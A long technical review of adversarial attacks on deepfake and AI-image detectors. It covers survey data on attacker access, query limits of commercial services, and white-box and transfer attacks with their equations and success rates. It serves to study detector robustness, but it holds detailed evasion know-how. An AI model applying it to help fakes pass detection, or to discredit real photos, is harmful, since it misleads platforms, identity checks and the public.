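| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Rarer combinations | 3.4% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

The figure of 25.1% appears twice by coincidence. Sixty-eight people reported no outside access, and another 68 left at least one question blank. Excluding the incomplete answers, the share that let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs rises to about 44%, and the share that gave no access to about a third. This assumes that people who skipped questions were like the rest, which may be wrong if they skipped them because the answers were sensitive.

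Outsiders had access to both the inputs and the parameters, the conditions for white-box evasion, in 11 of the 271 cases (4.1%). When access to the parameters was not required, the share was 34.6%. (The second figure may leave out the first 11 cases, since the combinations in the table that include both inputs and outputs add up to 39%.) Yet much of the research on attacks against deepfake detectors has assumed white-box access, as *MS-GAGA* (2025) points out. Such experiments are useful because they test a system against the worst case, as NIST (2025), the American standards agency, explains in its classification of attacks, but the usual attacker has less access than they assume.

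### Permitted queries and the needs of published attacks

In a query-based attack on a model that returns a score, the attacker makes a random change to the input, keeps it if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeats. If the model returns only a label, most changes don't affect the output, so the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. Both attacks take many queries, so Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that respondents permitted with the number that published attacks need.

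| Queries open to a third party | Share of respondents | Black-box papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Eight of the eleven papers fall in the query range that respondents reported least often, except for the range above 100,000, which three people reported. The mismatch is smaller than it looks because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that permits 5,000. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit. By the same reasoning, Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models. The estimate is wide because a limit of "under 100" could mean five queries or 95.

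The comparison is also inexact because respondents were asked how many outputs a third party could request during the model's entire lifetime, while attack papers count the queries for a single image. An interface that accepts 100 requests a day accepts 36,500 a year, and a model that answers fewer than 100 outside queries in its lifetime has almost no outside use, so some respondents may well have had a daily or per-user limit in mind. The share that permitted no queries is uncertain too, because the printed questionnaire has no such option and the paper elsewhere gives the share of respondents whose models outsiders could not query as 48.1%, not 36.5%.

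Grosse and colleagues took the attack figures from an overview in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), using the lowest number it gives for each attack, which makes the attacks look more efficient. The two attacks that needed the fewest queries averaged 27 and 73 against networks that recognise everyday objects, and both required scores. The attack that needed 73 queries on one network needed 197 on another, and 1,100 on that second network when the researchers capped the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the largest change. An attack that used only labels averaged 748 queries. *ARMOR++* (2026), a more recent paper on attacking deepfake detectors, still reports that query-based attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries.

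### Why transfer attacks matter most

In a transfer attack, the attacker only needs to submit the finished image once and doesn't need the target's parameters or outputs. Such an attack works in principle even against the 7.4% of systems that accepted inputs and returned nothing. Grosse and colleagues therefore call for more research on transfer, especially on attacks by people who know neither the model nor its training data.

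Their findings also suggest that a good surrogate may be easy to find. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third party's model, meaning they continued its training on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and start from the same model as the victim.

Transfer attacks are possible more often than query-based attacks, but they succeeded less often than the best query-based ones in the comparison by Mahmood and Rathbun. An attacker with unlimited queries might therefore prefer a query-based attack. The two methods can also be combined, as in the 27-query attack, which needs so few queries because it starts with information learned from another network.

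The survey is weaker evidence about detectors than about machine learning in general. Only 51.7% of respondents had models in production, and models still in development have no outside users, which inflates the share with no access. More than half worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 values, far fewer than the 150,528 in a small colour image. The sample was not random and leaned towards Europe and North America. The survey is also more than three years old, and companies have since put many more models behind public interfaces. The ranking of the three kinds of access (parameters rarely, answers sometimes, a single submission most often) seems more likely to still hold than any of the percentages.

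### Four ways of offering a detector

The survey did not cover deepfake detectors, so the comparison below is analysis, not a survey result. It applies the same questions about parameters, inputs, outputs and query limits to four common arrangements. The products named afterwards are examples of these arrangements, and naming them does not imply that anyone has evaded them.

| Arrangement | What an outsider learns | Attacks that become possible |
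|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Architecture, parameters and the score of any image | White-box attacks, with unlimited private trials |
| Public upload page or paid interface | A verdict and often a score for each file, up to a limit | Query-based attacks, transfer attacks, and training a surrogate on the answers |
| Hidden filter on a platform | At most, how the platform treats a post | Transfer attacks and slow, risky trial and error |
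| Forensic tool used in house | Usually nothing until the verdict has been given | Transfer attacks |

Laundering requires no access, so it is possible in every case.

**Published weights.** Anyone can download the complete trained file of yermandy's detector, *deepfake-detection*, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They can then compute gradients on their own computer, where the developer will never see their failed attempts. An organisation that deploys such a detector unchanged gives attackers white-box access, perhaps without realising it. If it fine-tunes the model first, the public file no longer matches the deployed model exactly but is still an excellent surrogate.

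A model can be open source without its trained weights being public. TrueMedia.org, a public-interest project against political deepfakes, announced in *Open source release* (2025) that it was winding down and making its detection models and platform code available, including for commercial use. It gives the trained weights only to applicants it has verified. An outsider without them has what NIST calls gray-box knowledge, which covers cases such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. That person could train a similar detector and attack it, but could not compute the original's gradients.

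Outsiders can query some detectors through **a public upload page or paid interface**. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 and names the likely generator. Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9 and sets a default limit of 100 requests a day, which business customers can have raised. Reality Defender returns one of three verdicts (authentic, suspicious or manipulated) with scores, and offers 50 free image scans a month or 1,000 for $399. Customers can use scores to pick out doubtful cases for a person to review, but attackers can also use them to check whether a change to an image is helping it evade detection.

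Researchers used this kind of access for *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors. They submitted clean and perturbed pictures to two commercial services and received scores for both kinds.

Limits of this size would rule out an attack that needs thousands of queries per image, at least for someone with one account and little time. They would not rule out the attacks that need the fewest queries, or stop someone from testing a few finished transfer examples to see which one works. The operator can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. The system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) recognised attacks after 20 to 45 queries on average.

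Some operators of deepfake detectors vet their users. Resemble AI gives approved journalists 90 scans a month, shared by up to three people at an outlet. TrueMedia, which has been revived at Georgetown University, grants trial access on request. Others are more open, such as Hive, whose free browser extension works without an account.

A closed interface can still come with public technical details. NVIDIA's *hive / ai-generated-image-detection*, which describes version 1.0 of Hive's image detector, identifies the network as EfficientNet-B4, a standard design. This gives outsiders gray-box knowledge, though how useful it is depends on whether the current version still uses that network. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* offers the most access of these examples. It is a free upload page that runs open-source research detectors, so an outsider can study the detection methods as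 well as query them.

When a platform runs a hidden filter, a person who posts a fake does not receive a score. Meta now sends creators notices that amount to a yes-or-no answer for each post. An attacker would have learned much less about any one image from Meta's earlier system, which acted on combined results.

Wrong guesses can also get an attacker's account suspended. The attacker starts with a fake that the filter catches, so the platform flags most of the early posts in a search. In an example in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a platform suspends an account after about five to ten flagged posts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that researchers should for this reason report flagged queries separately from the total. Its redesigned attacks cause fewer flags, but according to *Rewriting the Budget* they make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred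 flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. An attack whose query count looks modest in a paper can thus be unworkable on a social media platform, unless the attacker has many accounts.

Identity checks work in much the same way. According to Reality Defender, the company IDmission used Reality Defender's detector to investigate a selfie that someone had generated from a stolen ID photograph. An applicant who submitted such a selfie would probably learn only that the application had failed, not whether the selfie was the reason.

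When a forensic tool is used in house, the attacker may get a single attempt and never learn the result. *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (University at Buffalo, 2024) describes how journalists and police often had to send files to a researcher such as Siwei Lyu, because many of the best tools were available only to researchers. The maker of a fake could not have tested it against a tool on Lyu's computer, but could have built a surrogate if Lyu had published the method. Human analysis may also limit what a successful perturbation achieves, because a perturbation changes only the file. *GODDS* (Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) presents a service that considers the context of a suspected deepfake as well as the file.

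Many detectors fall under more than one access arrangement because vendors sell the same technology in several ways. Reality Defender's *Launch HN*, which announced its public interface, mentions that some long-standing clients run the company's platform on their own premises or on systems with no network connection. Outsiders cannot reach those copies, but they can still use the public interface, and if the two use similar models, an attacker can practise on the public one before attacking a client's. A platform or bank that buys its hidden filter from a vendor has the same problem, so keeping the filter's answers secret protects it only to the extent that the vendor's other customers cannot obtain them.

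## Experiments with full knowledge of the detector

Much of what researchers know about why detectors fail comes from experiments that assume white-box access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. With this access, an attacker can calculate the most damaging change to an image instead of searching for it by trial and error.

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest detector is a linear one. It multiplies each of an image's values by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability that the image is fake:

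p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%.

Suppose an attacker may move each value by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each of these changes lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight. For n values whose weights have an average size of m, the total change is

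Δs = −ε × n × m

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker moves each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score falls by about 5.9. A fake that scored 3 now scores about −2.9, and the detector's estimate of the probability that it is fake drops from 95% to 5%.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If the attacker moved each value up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically shift by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. In *RAID*'s experiments with real detectors, random noise lowered AUC by 10% to 16% on average, whereas calculated perturbations with the same limit lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though the researchers had calculated them on other detectors.

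Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They point out that the total effect grows with the number of input values, while the largest change to any single value stays the same. With the same average weight, the score of a model with 1,000 inputs would shift by only 0.04. Images are easy to attack partly because they contain so many values.

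An attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights for real detectors, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for a single step in the direction of the gradient to fool them. They tested this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, which is a large change but leaves such plain black-and-white images readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a non-linear network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

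Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, lists it as one of three kinds of explanation and finds no consensus. The arithmetic above only requires the score to be roughly linear over very short distances, so it does not depend on which explanation is right.

### The smallest change and the largest drop

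An attacker who can compute the gradient still has to decide what to aim for. One option is to look for the smallest perturbation δ that gets a fake past the threshold:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) < τ

Alternatively, the attacker fixes a budget and lowers the score as far as the budget allows:

minimise f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is again the detector's score, τ is the threshold, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the attacker's chosen measure.

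With a fixed budget, the attacker computes the gradient, moves the values a little in the direction that lowers the score, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent, and most later studies use some form of it. Finding the smallest change is harder because shrinking the change tends to raise the score. Carlini and Farid minimised a quantity that combines the two, ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ). They searched for a value of the constant c large enough that the detector misses the fake, but not so large that the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be.

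The attack's objective affects how to interpret the results. Minimizing the perturbation leaves the fake's score just below the threshold, so an operator who lowered the threshold slightly might catch it again. Using up a fixed perturbation budget can give the fake a much lower score than most photographs, in which case no threshold would catch it without also flagging most photographs.

### Carlini and Farid's white-box studies

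Carlini and Farid pursued both objectives against the ProGAN-trained detector from the Walz example. They randomly sampled 10,000 fakes from the 94,036 images its developers had released.

The first perturbations fooled the detector but were too small to be useful, because saving the picture as an uncompressed PNG file rounded them away. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 0.02 cut the true positive rate to 50%, and one of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Changing 26 of the picture's 150,528 values by 1/255 each amounts to a Euclidean size of 0.02.

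Carlini and Farid then limited the change in each pixel value to at most 1/255 of its range, the effect of flipping the lowest-order bit of the eight that store it. They used this kind of change for both objectives and also tried two attacks that work on many images at once.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Lowest-order bit of selected pixels | Half of fakes pass with 1% of pixels changed, 71.3% with 2%, 89.7% with 4%, and nearly all with less than 11% |
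| Largest drop in score | Lowest-order bit of 40% of pixels | AUC falls from 0.966 to 0.27 |
| Universal patch | A visible square covering 1% of the image | AUC falls from 0.966 to 0.085 |
| Latent space | One of the generator's inputs | AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.17 |

To find the smallest change, they repeatedly restored the pixels that mattered least and recalculated the rest. One per cent of the 50,176 pixels is about 500.

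The results for changing 11% and 40% of the pixels use different measures, so they don't show that changing more pixels achieved less. A fake just below a threshold set for 5% false positives still scores higher than about 95% of photographs, so it hardly lowers the AUC. When Carlini and Farid lowered the scores as far as they could and changed the lowest-order bit of every pixel, the AUC fell to 0.0005.

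These attacks need a separate calculation for each image. Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second, but someone with many fakes might prefer one pattern that works on all of them. Carlini and Farid calculated such a pattern, a square of coloured noise 24 pixels wide, from 5,000 images that were not in the test sample. With the square in the top left corner, the detector scored two example fakes as 98% and 86% real. This shows that a small part of an image can determine the detector's result, but people can see the square, which is a weakness in a practical attack.

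The latent-space attack changes how the generator makes a picture rather than editing the finished one. The generator, StyleGAN, produces a face from two sets of numbers, one for general features such as pose and hair colour and one for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid looked for a single setting of the second set that would make the detector classify the resulting faces as real, whatever the first set contained. The new faces differed slightly from the originals but looked just as realistic. This attack requires control of the generator, so it would not help someone who takes a ready-made portrait from a website, as the student behind Andrew Walz did.

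A second detector, built by Joel Frank and colleagues, had the same weakness. It uses frequency traces to detect fakes and identify which generator made them. Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the detector labelled a fake as real, not if it named the wrong generator. Flipping the lowest-order bit in half of the pixels cut the detector's true positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

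Carlini and Farid also reversed the attack on the ProGAN-trained detector to make real images look fake. To get half of the real images misclassified, they had to change just under 7% of the pixels, about seven times as many as for fakes. They found this surprising and did not explain it. Changing 7% of the pixels by one step each is still far too little for a viewer to notice, so someone could use the same method to discredit a genuine photograph.

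### Why the detectors are so sensitive

The perturbation that halved the detection of fakes had a Euclidean size of 0.02, which is very small even for an adversarial example. Reducing an object classifier with the same architecture and image size to chance performance had taken a perturbation more than 16 times as large. Elsewhere in their paper, Carlini and Farid put the difference at roughly 10 times. The comparison is approximate because the detector chooses between two categories while the object classifier chooses among many, and because the object classifier's figure comes from an earlier study.

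To find out what the detector was reacting to, Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 StyleGAN fakes and found a regular grid of 8-by-8-pixel squares. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, compresses images in blocks of that size. They suspected that compression had left traces in the training data, but had not confirmed it. If the real training images had JPEG traces and the synthetic ones did not, the detector could have learned to treat a faint grid as a sign of authenticity, and an attacker would only need to add one to a fake image to fool it.

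Later work supports the first half of this idea. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared common training collections and found that most of the real images used for this detector had gone through JPEG compression before its developers saved them as PNG files, but the synthetic images had not. Still, the detector cannot have relied mainly on JPEG traces, because compressing the test images barely reduced its AUC. If it had simply classified images with JPEG traces as real, it would have misclassified the compressed fakes.

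Other detectors do seem to have learned the difference between file formats. Grommelt and colleagues trained one on part of GenImage, a widely used dataset of real JPEG images and synthetic PNG images, and tested it on real portraits that had never been JPEG-compressed. It classified 80% of them as real, compared with 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavier compression. The portraits were photographs, so compression had no generator traces to erase. The detector evidently treated JPEG traces as a sign that an image was real.

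*AEROBLADE* (2024), the paper that introduced the detector of that name, describes an even clearer case. The developers of DIRE had stored the reconstruction differences of real images as JPEG files and those of synthetic images as PNG files. When the AEROBLADE researchers stored the differences for half of a set of synthetic images as high-quality JPEGs, DIRE classified that half as real. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) shows that the mismatch in GenImage can also distort tests of robustness. One detector's AUC appeared to rise when the researchers compressed the test images. Correcting the mismatch changed that trend but not the ranking of the detectors.

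A more general explanation is that detectors depend on fine detail, as Serrano and colleagues also argue, while object classifiers need little of it. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of the field, suggests that adversarial noise works well against deepfake detectors because it occupies the same high frequencies as the most important forensic clues.

An experiment in *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) fits this suggestion. The researchers removed the high frequencies, which hold the finest detail, from the images and trained two standard networks on what was left. The networks did worse on images from the dataset they were trained on, but better on other datasets and on disturbed images. When the networks were trained on the full images, their performance on other datasets and on disturbed images declined late in training, as they learned more of the fine detail.

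Reliance on fine detail cannot fully explain why these attacks succeed, however. According to *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023), detectors built on CLIP make little use of low-level traces. Yet when the RAID researchers attacked three CLIP-based detectors with full knowledge of them, the detectors' AUCs fell from 0.73–0.95 to 0.05 or less. Four other detectors did no better, including a retrained version of the one that Carlini and Farid had attacked.

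The RAID attacks used a budget of 16/255, and the researchers do not describe perturbations of that size as imperceptible. Their results therefore show that CLIP-based detectors are vulnerable, but not that a change of 1/255 would be enough to fool them. Dependence on fine detail may well explain why some detectors are extremely sensitive, while the vulnerability itself has a broader cause, such as the one Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

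### Video and compression

Sharing a video usually compresses it, which could remove a perturbation along with other fine detail. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) tested whether perturbations survive compression, using 280 manipulated videos, 70 from each of four methods for altering faces. They attacked two networks, XceptionNet and MesoNet, that classify one frame at a time. Other software first finds the face in each frame, crops it and resizes it for the network. Because the attackers knew this whole procedure, they could calculate a perturbation for the face that would still work after resizing, then paste the altered face back into the frame.

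These networks give each frame one score for "fake" and another for "real". Hussain and colleagues altered each frame to reduce the gap between the scores, stopping once "real" was ahead. The largest change to any pixel value in a frame averaged only about 1/255 for XceptionNet and 2/255 for MesoNet. The table gives the share of frames that the detectors accepted as real. In the compressed videos, each frame was a JPEG image.

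| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed | XceptionNet, compressed | MesoNet, uncompressed | MesoNet, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.85% | 58.46% | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| Compression-resistant | 99.91% | 98.23% | 99.67% | 99.50% |

The text of the paper gives slightly different averages, including 99.05% for the basic attack on uncompressed video across both detectors.

Compression clearly protected XceptionNet from the basic attack, though unevenly. The attack's success rate fell to 43% for two of the four manipulation methods but stayed at 95% for another, NeuralTextures. Compression protected MesoNet much less. The MesoNet figures also somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because MesoNet was only 77% to 90% accurate before any attack and would have classified some of these frames as real anyway.

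To make the perturbation survive compression, Hussain and colleagues calculated its effect on many altered copies of each frame. They blurred the copies, added noise, shifted them, or shrank and enlarged them, and then minimised the average gap between the scores:

minimise the average of max(fake score − real score, 0) over the altered copies

A change that works only on the exact original pixels adds little to this average, so the calculation tends to produce changes that still work after processing. None of the alterations involved compression, but the resulting perturbations also worked after compression.

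The resistant attack made larger changes to the pixels than the basic attack, about 3/255 for XceptionNet and 6/255 for MesoNet, which explains part of the improvement. When Hussain and colleagues limited both attacks to 2/255, the basic attack fooled the detector on 75% of compressed frames and the resistant attack on 85%. The resistant attack also worked under H.264, which is commonly used to share video and compresses across frames. Even at a very high compression level, it fooled XceptionNet on 80% of the frames and MesoNet on 90%.

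Hussain and colleagues tested a detector that processes seven frames at a time and so might pick up differences in the perturbation from one frame to the next. It had come third in a public deepfake detection contest. On 200 fake videos, it classified 92% of the sequences correctly before the attack. The resistant attack reduced this to zero, with or without compression, but needed a perturbation of about 15/255, more conspicuous than the perturbations needed against single-frame detectors.

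The researchers compressed the videos themselves instead of uploading them to a platform. For the frame-by-frame detectors, the percentages are based on frames rather than videos. A platform that flags a video if even a few frames look fake would catch more than these percentages suggest, at least where the attack leaves some frames detectable.

### Detectors based on reconstruction error

Two studies published in 2026 show that detectors that measure reconstruction error are also vulnerable to attack, even though they work very differently from ordinary classifiers and might have been harder to fool.

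Demchenko and colleagues attacked three methods that require no training: AEROBLADE, HFI and a newer one called RDD, which also compares an image's reconstruction error with that of a rotated copy. To evade them, an attacker has to raise a fake's reconstruction error. The attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder because it is a neural network.

The researchers did this in two ways. In their latent-space attack, they perturbed the image so that the encoder's compressed version of it was as far as possible from that of the original, which made it hard for the decoder to reconstruct. (Carlini and Farid's latent-space attack instead changed the input to a generator.) In their pixel-space attack, they directly increased the distance between the perturbed image and its reconstruction, measured with LPIPS, a metric designed to approximate human judgements of similarity.

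Both attacks generally reduced the detectors' AUCs to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. The pixel-space attack was stronger but more visible, with an LPIPS distance from the original of 0.38 at 3/255, compared with 0.24 for the latent-space attack. RDD was slightly more robust than the other detectors. An additional component of RDD measures how well the generator can remove noise from the compressed image. This component became more accurate as the latent-space attack grew stronger, because the perturbation made the fake atypical for the generator. The experiments used only 300 synthetic and 100 real images, which is enough to establish such large drops but too few to rank the detectors reliably.

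In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used much more data. They studied AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE², which measures the error in the compressed version of the image. For each of four generators, they tested the methods on 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images. DIRE reconstructs an image in many steps, and an ordinary gradient calculation has to keep all of them in memory. To avoid this, they used the adjoint method, which works backwards through the process without storing every step. With a budget of 8/255, they cut the accuracy of all 12 combinations of method and generator to nearly 0%. At 1/255, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of images correctly.

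Both studies also tested attackers who lacked some of this knowledge. Demchenko and colleagues calculated perturbations on one autoencoder and tested detectors that used others. The attack remained effective, although detectors using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, an older generator, tended to do better than the rest. Jiang and colleagues changed both the detection method and the generator on which it had been trained. Average accuracy then fell to between 49% and 52%, which they describe as random guessing.

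That description can mislead, because the detectors usually gave every image the same label instead of guessing. This produces 50% accuracy when half of the images are real. Which label they give matters a great deal to an attacker. To explore this, Jiang and colleagues tested the detectors on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labelled all of them real, while a DIRE detector trained on images from one generator, ADM, labelled all of them fake.

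If perturbed images produce the same response, AEROBLADE would miss the fakes, but that DIRE detector would still catch them. It would also still recognise most genuine photographs, because an attacker would normally perturb only the fakes. Jiang and colleagues perturbed both. Their transfer results therefore show that perturbations disrupt unfamiliar detectors, but this disruption does not always let fakes evade detection.

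Demchenko and colleagues compressed or blurred the perturbed fakes. Light processing improved detection slightly, probably because it damaged the perturbation. Heavier processing did more damage to the traces the detectors rely on, and detection got worse again. Compressing images on upload therefore offers little protection to a detector of this type.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the faintness of the signal. They compared the change that an attack causes in the reconstruction error with the original size of that error:

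ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the pattern of reconstruction errors for the original image and φ(x′) is the pattern for the perturbed one. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the change in the pattern was nearly as large as the original pattern. The values for LaRE² were lower. Random noise with the same limit had a smaller effect in most cases, and DIRE was about 85% accurate on noisy images from the generator FLUX.

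For AEROBLADE, the change was far larger for fakes than for real images. An attacker can raise a fake's reconstruction error without a fixed limit but cannot lower a photograph's error below zero. Carlini and Farid had also found it easier to pass off a fake as real than the reverse. Their detector did not use reconstruction error, so the reason may be different.

### The worst case and its limits

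White-box experiments measure the worst case. A successful attack shows that a perturbation within the budget can fool the detector, so the detector is not robust against anyone who can find that perturbation. A failed attack proves much less, because another attacker may use a better method.

Resistance to perturbations made for other detectors is also weak evidence of robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested perturbations made for three detectors on a fourth, Corvi, which kept an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76. A white-box test then showed that Corvi was not inherently immune. In RAID, the AUC of a detector with the same design fell from 0.99 to 0.00 when the attackers knew its parameters.

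Worst-case results are also a poor guide to which detector will do better in use, since nearly all detectors fall to about the same level. On uncompressed video, XceptionNet did marginally worse than MesoNet against the basic attack, but after compression it still recognised 42% of the perturbed frames as fake, compared with 7% for MesoNet.

These experiments also cannot show how many attackers would know a detector's parameters. Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their evaluation because such attacks require access to the deployed model. That is reasonable for a platform's hidden filter, but not for a detector with published weights. Even when the parameters are secret, an attacker can run the same calculations on a surrogate model. Carlini and Farid began their black-box experiment this way, with a white-box attack on a classifier they had trained themselves.

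## Experiments without access to the detector

For their black-box experiment, Carlini and Farid trained a surrogate classifier that made roughly three times as many errors as the detector they meant to fool. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the target's ResNet-50. They trained it on one or two million images (the paper gives both totals), half of them fakes from ProGAN, which had also produced the target's training fakes. On StyleGAN images, which neither model was trained on, the surrogate had an AUC of 0.85 and the target 0.96.

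Carlini and Farid then changed the pixel values of the fakes by at most 1/255 each to fool the surrogate, whose AUC fell to 0.003. The same images cut the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22, without any queries to the target. Carlini and Farid describe this as the weakest of their attacks but also the most realistic, since a social network or dating site would probably keep its detector private.

However, the attackers had an advantage because both models belonged to the same family of networks and were trained on fakes from the same generator. The target was also unusually sensitive to small changes. The experiment shows that keeping a detector's parameters secret does not make it safe, but it provides little evidence about targets that differ more from the surrogate.

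### Why perturbations carry over

According to Carlini and Farid, attacks transfer because two classifiers that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between real and fake. A change that pushes an image across one boundary therefore often pushes it across the other.

For the linear detector described earlier, it is possible to calculate how similar two models have to be. Suppose an attacker moves each of an image's n values by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. This lowers the target's score wherever the two models' weights have the same sign, and raises it wherever the signs differ. If the target's weights all have size m and a share a of the signs agree, the target's score changes by

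Δs = −ε × n × m × (2a − 1)

The effects cancel out when a is 0.5, as they do with random noise, and the attack is as effective as a white-box attack when a is 1. With the earlier figures (150,528 values, weights of 0.01 and a fake that scores 3), a perturbation of 1/255 brings the score below zero if about 75% of the signs agree, while a perturbation of 8/255 needs only 53%.

Real networks are not linear, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest why a mediocre surrogate can be good enough and why larger perturbations transfer better. A long calculation on the surrogate can mislead the attacker, because it starts to exploit quirks that no other model shares. *RAID* stopped its attack after ten rounds for this reason.

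### Winning detectors from a public competition

In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, competitors built detectors for face-swapped videos, and the winners published their designs. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) attacked four models from the top three entries. They first mapped which parts of a frame most influenced each model's classification. The models responded to similar features, such as the edges of the face, eyes, lips and teeth, which suggested that one perturbation might fool several of them.

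Preprocessing made this harder. Like the detectors that Hussain and colleagues attacked, each model classifies only a crop of the face. The teams used different software to find faces, so the crops had different edges. The teams also resized and normalised the crops differently. A perturbation aligned with the pixels of one crop is therefore misaligned in another.

Neekhara and colleagues allowed for these differences by calculating each perturbation on many shifted, resized and noisy copies of the frame. Hussain and colleagues had used the same method against compression. The table gives success rates for the simple attack, then for this more robust version.

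| Surrogate | Target: Selim, EfficientNet-B7 | Target: NTech Lab, EfficientNet-B7 | Target: WM, XceptionNet | Target: WM, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim, EfficientNet-B7 | – | 59.5% → 89.0% | 57.0% → 72.5% | 38.5% → 62.0% |
| NTech Lab, EfficientNet-B7 | 94.0% → 99.0% | – | 66.5% → 72.0% | 49.5% → 76.5% |
| WM, XceptionNet | 13.0% → 49.0% | 12.5% → 33.5% | – | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| WM, EfficientNet-B3 | 21.0% → 46.5% | 15.5% → 35.0% | 22.0% → 47.5% | – |

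The average across the twelve pairs rose from 38% to 61%. Some of that gain came from larger pixel changes, since the robust attack changed pixels by an average of 3.4/255 and the simple one by 2/255.

Attacks transferred best between the two EfficientNet-B7 models, although different teams had built them and used different face-detection software. The two models from Team WM shared that software but had different networks, and even the robust attack transferred between them less than half the time. The network design therefore seems to have mattered more than the face-detection software. Transfer between two models also depended on which one the attack was designed to fool. NTech Lab's model was the hardest to fool with a small perturbation, and the perturbations that did fool it transferred best.

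The researchers also calculated a single pattern that someone could add to every frame of any video. A pattern made for NTech Lab's model fooled the other three models on 75% to 94.5% of videos. It changed pixel values by up to 40/255 and was easier to see, but anyone could use a shared copy without knowing how to calculate one.

These rates come from 100 fake and 100 real videos, excluding any that the target had misclassified before the attack. They count both fakes that the attack made pass as real and real videos that it made pass as fake, so the rate for fakes alone could be higher or lower. The four models also had AUCs of only about 0.72 on the competition's test set, so some of the correct verdicts that the attack overturned may have been only narrowly correct.

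### The Thales benchmark

In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues, who work at the defence and technology company Thales, published a more systematic test. They chose five detectors with different methods:

- Xception (2017), a general-purpose convolutional network that often serves as a baseline
- SPSL (2021), which analyses the phase spectrum
- SRM (2021), which filters out fine-grained noise
- RECCE (2022), which learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them
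- UCF (2023), which tries to separate the traces that all forgery methods leave from those specific to one method

All five were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos manipulated with four methods. Serrano and colleagues attacked test images from that collection and from Celeb-DF, which uses another face-swapping method. They used three attacks and limited the change in any pixel value to 9/255. The first two were FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD). Diao and colleagues designed the third, FPBA, to attack detectors of generated images. It randomly alters the image's frequency spectrum while computing the perturbation and attaches extra models to the surrogate, so that the perturbation depends less on any one model.

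| What the attacker faces | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different model, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Known model, Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different model, Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

FPBA was especially effective against the frequency-based detectors, but overall it transferred less well than PGD, a much simpler attack. Serrano and colleagues implemented FPBA themselves from the published pseudocode, so these figures may understate its effectiveness.

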